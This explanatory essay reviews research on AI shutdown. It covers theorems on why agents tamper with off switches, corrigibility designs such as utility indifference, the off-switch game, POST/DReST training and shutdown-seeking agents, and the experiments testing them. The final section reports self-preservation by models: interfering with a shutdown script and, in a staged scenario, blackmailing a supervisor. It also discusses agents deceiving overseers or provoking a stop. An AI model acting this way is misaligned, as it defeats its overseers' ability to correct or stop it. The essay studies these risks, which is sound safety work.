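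Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that doesn't mind whether it continues. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a short run to three in a long run, because it prefers four to three when both runs are short. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. It has a preference in at least 30, and each of these preferences could give it a reason to influence the shutdown button.

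This result assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, either ranking one higher or treating them as exactly equal. Thornley looks for a solution in agents that cannot always do this.

Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent may tamper with its shutdown even when doing so takes time and effort. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now. If its operators will shut it down after the first step unless it spends that step preventing them, it will give up the 50 facts to find 101 at the second step. A more patient agent would give up even more. Developers could make agents less patient, but impatient agents are less useful because they neglect work whose benefits come later.

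The theorems apply only to agents that meet their assumptions, so a designer might try to build an agent that violates one. The obvious choice is the assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering, since developers could train it to avoid interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that they could be sure of the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the method that its trainers penalised, so that it doesn't block the button but still misleads people into not pressing it. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

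### A request to stop is evidence

Thorstad objects that nobody in this setup has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when he tells it to. An agent's preferences may also change once someone makes a request.

A shutdown request is evidence that people see a problem. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 if all goes well and minus 10,000 if it leads to catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 40. The agent first estimates the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, so it prefers to continue, which is worth about 90 on average. Then people ask it to stop. The agent estimates that they would ask in 90% of cases where continuing would be catastrophic, but in only 1% of other cases. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, raises the chance of catastrophe to about 8%. Continuing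 is now worth about minus 735 on average, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thornley's theorem still holds, but the agent now chooses Cause instead of Prevent.

The result depends on what the agent values and whom it trusts. If it values catastrophe at only minus 100, continuing is still worth about 83 after the request, so the agent resists. It also resists if it expects people to ask in half of all harmless cases, because the request then raises the chance of catastrophe only to about 0.2%. People do stop agents for minor reasons, and an agent that expects this has less reason to infer serious danger from a request. A defender of Thornley's argument can therefore say that a request helps only if the agent shares people's view of what is harmful and regards their requests as good evidence of danger.

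Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying a request, which breaks the assumption that tampering doesn't matter to it. Thornley doubts that developers can train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that they need to do so only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore an urgent request to stop, and he finds it hard to see why it would. He accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but compares them to his dog, which also disobeys him without endangering his life.

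An agent can indeed be imperfect without being indifferent to everything people care about. But Thornley's worry about an aversion to tampering also applies to respect for human wishes, because developers can't directly measure how strong either one is or which situations it covers. Anyone defending the pessimistic conclusion, or confident in the optimistic one, would need to show whether training is likely to leave that respect too weak or too narrow.

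### Counting possible goals

If nobody knows what goals future agents will have, it may help to ask how many possible goals favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

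Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once it shuts down, it stays in one state forever. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has an average reward of 1/2. In the right room the agent can pick the better of two states, which raises the average to 2/3. The left room's average is about 0.58 for an agent that hardly discounts the future. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they use this average, with some adjustments, to measure it.

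Turner and colleagues also prove, without assuming that rewards are drawn at random, that however the rewards are set, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the right room as favour shutdown. In this sense "most" reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad illustrates the result with a reward of 3 for the shutdown state, 2 for each of the two main states on the left and 1 for each of those on the right. An agent with these rewards shuts down. If the shutdown state swaps rewards with a state on the right, the agent goes right to collect the 3. If it swaps with the state on the left where the agent can stay, a sufficiently patient agent goes left.

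Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The main requirement is that the decision process is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one sets up the model. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to choose it over both rooms, so people could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same and value them like a single shutdown state, but then the number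 of states would no longer help much in predicting what the agent will do.

A defender of the counting argument can say that real goals depend on differences between states of the outside world, such as whether a supplier has been paid, but not on differences between harmless states in Dreamland. That seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents will have, and the counting argument was meant to work without such an assumption.

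Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on rearranged versions of them. Many rearrangements favour staying on, but that matters only if training could easily have produced one of them.

### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the counting argument to training. They assume that an agent learns some reward function, which may differ from the one its trainers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is the best possible. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

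Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or move to other states, none of which it encountered in training. Changing the rewards of these states doesn't affect its behaviour in training, so every rearrangement of these rewards is also in the training-compatible set. Some of the states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them, but in this model it collects the shutdown state's reward only once.

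Suppose the shutdown state gives a one-time reward of 40, and three recurrent states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at every step. The agent can reach any of the three in one step and stay there. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The agent shuts down because the best recurrent state is worth only 30. If we swap the 40 with the reward of any recurrent state, staying in that state is worth 400 and shutdown is worth at most 3, so the agent avoids shutdown.

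The three possible swaps give three new goals that fit the training as well as the original does. If training is equally likely to produce any of the four, the agent has a 25% chance of shutting down. In general, with *n* suitable recurrent states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 75% for three states and 99% for ninety-nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and training must select it at random from the compatible set. There must be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and little discounting of the future, and the agent must not be able to reach any state it met in training. The ban on negative rewards matters a great deal. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, mention an earlier design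 in which shutdown has a reward of zero and everything else has a negative reward. An agent built this way shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

Thorstad disputes the assumption of random selection. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned what theft is and can recognise a new case. Being able to kill the snake or use it to scare children hardly makes them less likely to leave it alone. He argues that modern AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour them in situations it never met in training.

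Thorstad is probably right about random selection, at least for language models, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves ask for research on whether their assumptions hold. It is less clear how far good behaviour extends beyond training. In his companion paper, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows the model can give the right answer about an imagined case, but it is little evidence of what an agent with tools would do.

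Gunter and colleagues analyze mathematically whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so when the environment changes slightly. Suppose that every nearly optimal way for the agent to act in the first environment leads it to shut down within some average number of steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, an agent that is even closer to optimal takes at most about one step longer. For systems such as language models, they also give a limit on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change. But they found that even a tiny change can make a safe agent unsafe if the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. They call this exception "playing dead".

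An agent with harmful goals could also behave well in training, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), as long as it predicts that its supervisors would penalise misbehaviour. It would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce those goals. Once it detected that training was over, it could act differently. This challenges Thorstad's argument more seriously than random selection does, because the agent has learned what people want and still doesn't act on it when nobody can penalise it.

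The argument assumes that training produces such goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that developers could prevent these goals fairly easily, because they would be trying to, whereas evolution never tried to stop humans from seeking power. The paper still predicts that, by default, systems that plan in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few examples of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more could improve safety. Whether that would be enough depends on whether agents learn to respect shutdown requests or only to behave well when someone might penalise them.

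## Designs for agents that accept being switched off

Thornley's theorem implies that an agent meeting his assumptions will tamper with its shutdown button whenever it has a preference about whether the button is pressed. A designer can try to make both outcomes equally good for the agent, give it a reason to want people's judgement, remove its preferences about how long it runs, or make shutdown its goal. A separate line of work covers agents that learn by trial and error, which may pick up a habit of avoiding interruptions without reasoning about them.

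### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied a design called utility indifference in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, explain how it works. The agent has two utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes. The normal one applies as long as nobody presses the button, and the other applies after a press and rewards shutting down. That alone would not help, because the agent would still try to bring about whichever case it expected to score higher in. So the design adds a correction, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, that makes the two cases equal in the agent's own estimate:

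value if pressed = value of shutting down + (expected value of continuing − expected value of shutting down)

For the agent in the earlier table, continuing is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 40. The correction adds 60 to shutting down, so Prevent, Leave and Cause are all worth 100, however likely each makes the button being pressed. If tampering takes any effort, the agent prefers to leave the button alone.

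The design's main weakness follows from the same arithmetic. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 1 point, the agent will leave it broken, because it gains nothing from a working button and would end up with 99 points instead of 100. It has as little reason to make sure that any sub-agents it creates will shut down. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do both.

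The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. For example, before moving a company's supplier records to a new system, it might be able to give up 2 points to make a backup that helps only if someone stops it halfway. The correction makes the pressed case worth as much to the agent as the unpressed case whatever it does, so it gains nothing from the backup and doesn't make one. If someone then stops it halfway, it accepts the stop but may leave the records in a mess.

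The correction also has to be exact. With a correction of 55 the agent still prefers to continue, and with 65 it prefers to be stopped, so Thornley's theorem applies again in both cases. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to have this precise balance than to train one to want to shut down. The balance is easy to program into an agent whose utility function is written in code, but language models don't have a utility function of this kind.

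### Learning without a bias against interruptions

An agent trained with rewards can learn to avoid interruptions simply because they reduce its reward. Suppose an agent chooses each morning between a large batch of invoices, worth 10 points once paid, and a small batch worth 7. Staff stop half of the large batches before payment, and the agent then earns nothing that day. A large batch therefore earns 5 points on average, so the agent learns to choose small ones, although nobody intended to teach it this.

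In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy they called safe interruptibility. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, summarise it as training agents with a suitable learning algorithm, such as Q-learning or a modified version of SARSA. Ordinary SARSA values a first step using the action that actually came next, including a stop that staff imposed, so it values the large batch at 5. Q-learning uses the best action that was available next, whatever staff made the agent do. Paying was available and worth 10, so the large batch keeps its value of 10 and the agent goes on choosing it.

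This works only if the algorithm treats the interruption as a change in the agent's action. If the agent instead observes a new situation, "staff have stopped me", in which it can earn nothing, even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid being stopped. An agent that learns nothing from interruptions also misses the reasons for them. If staff are stopping large batches because these contain more errors, the agent won't learn that unless someone also changes the rewards.

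The larger limitation is that safe interruptibility deals only with what an agent learns from past interruptions. If an agent can work out from a memo that its operators plan to stop it at five o'clock, it can have a reason to prevent that even if it has never been stopped before.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, which describes an agent that would want its off switch to work. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) sets out the rules. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the act or switch the agent off. The agent and the person receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the act is worth.

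Suppose an agent thinks an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a person who never errs, the person approves the good act and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The off switch is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 points to this agent. It would give up as much as 4 points to repair a broken switch, while an agent with utility indifference would give up nothing.

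People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring to the person beats acting at once only when the person's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. At an error rate of 30%, deferring gains the agent only 1 point over acting, and at 50% the agent does better to ignore the person. An agent that is certain the act is worth +10 never gains by deferring, because deferring is then worth 10 − 10*e*, which is never more than 10.

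Agrawal and colleagues prove a more general version for an agent whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. In their model, people err more often when less is at stake, and *β* measures how error-prone they are. With *β* = 1, a person approves an act worth 1 about 73% of the time and an act worth 3 about 95% of the time. The agent is willing to wait exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, it waits if it expects the act to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

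The agent's willingness to defer therefore shrinks as it learns. If it halves its uncertainty, the expected value above which it acts without asking falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so an agent that expects 0.3 from an act defers at first but later acts alone. This does no harm if what it learned is true, but people need an off switch most when an agent is confident and wrong, and that is when it expects to gain nothing by asking them.

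*Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. First, the argument that an agent will defer assumes that it values learning, which is true of agents that maximise average payoff but not of agents that follow certain other decision rules. Second, even an agent that values learning may doubt that it will learn people's real preferences by watching how they use the switch. This second reason is broader than the problem of human error. For example, a manager who stops an agent to protect her own budget has made no mistake, but her decision is weak evidence of what the company wants.

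Agrawal and colleagues also found that agents which defer when alone may not defer together. In their example, one marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint result is 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with *σ* and *β* equal to 1. The first agent expects these payoffs:

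| First agent's choice | If the second launches | If the second waits | If the second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second campaign will not run, the first agent prefers waiting to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48. If the second agent launches or waits, the first prefers to launch, because this prevents the manager from running only the second campaign, which the first agent thinks is bad. For a similar reason, the second agent prefers to launch if the first does. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking.

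The margins in this example are tiny, with 0.48 just inside the limit of 0.5, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for several other ways of combining the two results. They prove that deference always carries over from one agent to two when the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs, but a small departure from that sum can break it. For example, if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign behaves as if it expected 0.55, and launches.

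The agents in this example choose simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. Real agents may do better or worse if they can communicate. The example also lets an agent launch without permission, whereas a company that keeps the launch controls out of its agents' reach doesn't depend on their willingness to wait.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes a different kind of agent, which has preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of a run until shutdown. By his definition, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

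POST avoids Thornley's second theorem because lacking a preference is different from an exact tie. The fact-finding agent can lack a preference between finding three facts in a short run and finding three in a long run, and still lack one when it could find four in the short run.

In the real world, an agent can rarely choose directly how long it runs, but it may be able to change the odds of an early shutdown. A later version of the work by Cullen and colleagues, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives the example of an agent drafting a mayor's speech. The agent has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score only 3 and 8. An ordinary agent would do this because it raises the average score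 from 6 to 6.5. Thornley proves that an agent that meets POST and some other conditions would not, because its draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. Such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down.

Such an agent still prepares for being stopped. It would make a backup that loses 2 points in a full run but saves 20 in a run that ends halfway, because it considers both cases. An agent with utility indifference considers only the full run, so it wouldn't make this backup. Neither agent would give up any points to repair a broken shutdown button, because the repair changes only the probability of being stopped, so their operators have to maintain the button.

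#### Measuring and rewarding the behaviour

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures and a way to train agents to do well on them. They tested simple agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. In one gridworld that Cullen and colleagues describe, the agent is shut down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown by one step. At best, the agent collects a coin worth 2 without the delay and a coin worth 4 with it.

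Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. If *p*(*l*) is the probability that its run has length *l*, then

Neutrality = −Σ *p*(*l*) × log₂ *p*(*l*)

With two lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, one that chooses one length 75% of the time scores 0.81, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0.

Usefulness measures how well the agent does given the length it has chosen:

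Usefulness = Σ *p*(*l*) × (average coins in runs of length *l* ÷ most coins possible in runs of length *l*)

If an agent chooses short and long runs equally often, always takes the best coin in the short ones, and collects half of what is possible in the long ones, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The training method is the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row and earns less for a length it has already chosen often. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

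reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* means that a long run with richer coins doesn't automatically earn more reward. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the agent has chosen the long run in all ten runs so far. On the eleventh run, the best long run earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the best short run earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier choices, so it earns the most by choosing at random with equal chances and then collecting all it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes reward also maximizes Neutrality and Usefulness.

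#### What the tests found

Thornley and colleagues trained each agent on a single gridworld, which left open whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted copies of others, and tested them on 200 they had not met in any form. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for collecting coins:

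| Algorithm | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on, but the DReST agents were more useful in new ones, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising their training. All the agents still missed at least a quarter of the coins they could have collected for the lengths they chose.

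Researchers also used DReST to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the coin problem. In 1,000 new problems, it always chose either the best long run (436 times) or the best short run (564 times). In a further test, a model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but this would weaken oversight. A model with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. The drop is large, but 47% is also about what one would expect from a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random.

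The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. Its two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 2,048 office-style tasks such as writing a policy memo. The test then used 500 problems like the mayor's speech, where influencing shutdown raises the average score but lowers the score at each length:

| Result | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
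|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality when choosing between runs | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Random choice would give about 50% in the middle row, so 30% and 23% suggest that the models learned more than randomness. This is the most encouraging result so far, because the training problems never involved changing the odds of shutdown. Both rates are still well above the 0% that the theory predicts. Llama also generalized too broadly and tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. Both models chose from a list of options, whereas a model with tools and a long task has to recognize for itself that an action would delay its shutdown, without being offered a labelled alternative.

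#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time and otherwise collects one coin. If each coin is worth 1, the neutral agent averages 1.5 and the ordinary agent 2. The neutral agent still gets the maximum Usefulness score of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

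Thorstad likens this to a bad argument for not paying tax. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent disregards the fact that pressing the button makes a longer and richer run more likely. Thorstad adds that the number of coins lost this way can grow without limit. If the long run offers 100 coins and the short run 1, the neutral agent averages 50.5. With two possible lengths, the agent always loses less than half of the coins it could have had, but with ten lengths, only one of which offers a substantial reward, the loss approaches 90%.

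Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley replies that an agent has to choose at random only when it directly chooses how long it runs. In most real work, the length is uncertain and other people largely decide it, and in those cases a neutral agent can work as hard as any other. This seems right for the office agent, which pays invoices until someone stops it. It is less convincing for an agent that has to decide whether to ask for another hour to finish a report, where a random choice is worse than a good one. No test has yet measured how useful neutral agents are in the everyday sense, but Cullen and colleagues plan to run one.

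Thorstad questions whether this safety tax, the usefulness given up for a safety measure, is justified if the danger is smaller than Thornley thinks. Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents whose goals have turned out wrong, and it is worth the lost usefulness only if it is easier to train than good goals are. He expects it to be easier because the rule is simple and a trainer can observe the length of a run exactly. His expectation is plausible but untested.

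### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. To make the agent useful, its operators block shutdown until it has done its work. For example, an office agent of this kind would pay invoices because its operators had promised to switch it off afterwards.

The obstacle can also serve as a tripwire. Developers who worry that an agent might learn to break into computer systems could place its shutdown button where only an agent with that ability could reach it. While the agent lacks the ability, its best way to get shut down is to do its work. If it learns to break in, it reaches the button and shuts itself down, and the developers find out that it had become dangerous.

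Goldstein and Robinson give two more reasons to prefer this goal. It is easy to specify, for instance as reducing the agent's use of computing power below a certain level, and trainers can reward an agent for doing so. It also has a natural end, because an agent that has shut down takes no further steps to check that it succeeded. An agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has done so, and may keep making and counting them.

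*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an agent whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal, for when it can't, is to do its work. Conitzer places the agent in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox should be just strong enough that an agent able to leave it would worry its developers. An agent that capable should then reach the button and end the run, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure.

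Conitzer shows informally that developers would never create a dangerous agent if four conditions held:

- Every dangerous set of abilities lies above a weaker set that is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an agent in between before they try a stronger one.
- That agent presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

He offers these conditions mainly to show how much could go wrong. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model may be so much stronger than the last that no agent of intermediate ability exists. The agent may delay, perhaps to finish its other work or make sure that its shutdown will last. And the developers may make the button harder to reach and try again. The fourth condition looks weakest, since a company whose new model keeps switching itself off has a strong commercial reason to reinforce the inner sandbox.

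An agent that prefers to be shut down but can't reach the button may try to make people press it. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015, and it follows from Thornley's theorem, since such an agent will choose to cause the button to be pressed. The office agent could start paying invoices into the wrong accounts because it has learned that its operators stop it when it does. This would work faster if the company had a better emergency stop.

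Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can make misbehaviour an ineffective way for an agent to get shut down. They suggest a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can barely run but keeps it operating for some time. Similarly, if an agent makes wrong payments, a company could withdraw its access to the bank but leave it running. Either response stops the harm without immediately fulfilling the agent's goal of shutdown. But the response deters misbehaviour only if the agent expects it, and it can't undo earlier harm. If the agent sends confidential emails, a single provocation may do unacceptable harm.

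They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test training methods safely, and then deploying agents with ordinary goals. This keeps deployed agents from provoking their users into shutting them down, but those agents lack the built-in tripwire.

Training could instill the wrong goal. An agent that learned to value pressing the button, rather than the shutdown that follows, would have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing. One that regarded all copies of its model as itself might not be satisfied until every copy had stopped. A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist attempts to change its goal, so Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may not be very corrigible, even though it is easy to switch off.

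Two of Conitzer's worries concern everyday use. An agent might look for a way to shut down instead of working, though he expects that developers could get it to give up soon and turn to its task. Or it might serve people well for years, until they depend on it, and then find a way to shut down. Falling back on an older model might not help, because the same discovery could let that model shut down too.

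### What each design assumes and gives up

| Design | What has to be true | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The correction exactly balances continuing against stopping | An agent that maintains its button and prepares for a stop |
| Safe interruptibility | The agent learns from rewards, and a stop looks to it like a change in its own action | Anything the agent could have learned from being stopped |
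| Off-switch game | The agent wants what people want, is unsure what that is, and trusts their judgement | Speed, because the agent waits for approval |
| No preference about length | Training on simple choices carries over to real work | Some of the benefit of longer runs |
| Seeking shutdown | Dangerous abilities lead to the button before they lead to harm | Reliable service, because the agent may stop early or provoke a stop |

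Cullen and colleagues point out that most designs for shutdown are hard to build with machine learning or hard to test on current systems. They count three with experimental support: safe interruptibility, POST, and a 2025 method by Rubi Hudson, which trains an agent to accept shutdown requests but otherwise behave as if it could refuse them without losing anything. Some designs can be combined. Safe interruptibility concerns only how an agent learns, and Conitzer intends his safety valve to supplement other precautions. But an agent cannot both have shutdown as its goal and have no preference about when its run ends, so a developer has to choose between a shutdown goal and POST.

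## Whether present models let themselves be shut down

Researchers have tried to stop widely used AI models mid-task and counted how often the models comply. The rates range from almost never to almost always, and much of the variation comes from how the experimenters word the request and where they put it.

### A maths task cut short

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models of the 2025 generation. As Thorstad describes the set-up, a model works through a list of maths problems and runs a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it gets a notice that running the command again will start a script that shuts it down. A compliant model runs the command and stops there. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, which meant it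 had interfered with the shutdown.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 more clearly that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task only reduced its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

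The position of the instruction also mattered. A company that builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any user's message. Developers generally train models to give this text more weight than what users write, yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of position, which is a practical problem because companies would normally put such a rule in the system prompt.

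A much smaller replication on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, also found resistance to shutdown. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in the original. That gap is a little wider than chance alone usually produces, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that resistance occurs.

### Whether the models misunderstood

A model in this experiment has to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that prevents it from finishing them. In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. According to Thorstad, they kept the strengthened request and told three leading models to comply with it by continuing to ask for the next problem, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when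 they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable system. The second result is stronger evidence for their view, because a model that cared about its own survival would have had more reason to resist after learning it would be wiped.

In Schlatter and colleagues' results, ambiguity seems a good explanation for the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which complied as soon as someone asked them to. It seems an incomplete explanation for Grok 4, which resisted in two-thirds of trials even when the message specified that the shutdown should override the task, an instruction that is hard to misread. Even where ambiguity is the cause, a company doesn't know in advance which wording a particular model needs, so an instruction that works only in its best version is a weak control.

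Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the experiment that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- Resistance in the maths task did no significant harm, let alone catastrophic harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- Once the researchers asked for compliance, the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests.

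The first reason applies to catastrophes, not to everyday shutdowns such as stopping the office agent. The second was fair when he wrote it, but newer experiments cover many more tasks. The third applies only to trials that included an instruction to allow shutdown, because without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### From staged crises to ordinary work

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that drew more public attention. As LawAI describes it, they put 16 models in charge of email at simulated companies and gave each a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

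*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak evidence of self-preservation. The scenario offered only two options, and only the harmful one let the model keep pursuing its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also reasoned about their value to the company instead of their own interests. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 similarly traced such behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language the risk fell to almost nothing, and the DeepMind team noted that companies almost never use it in real prompts.

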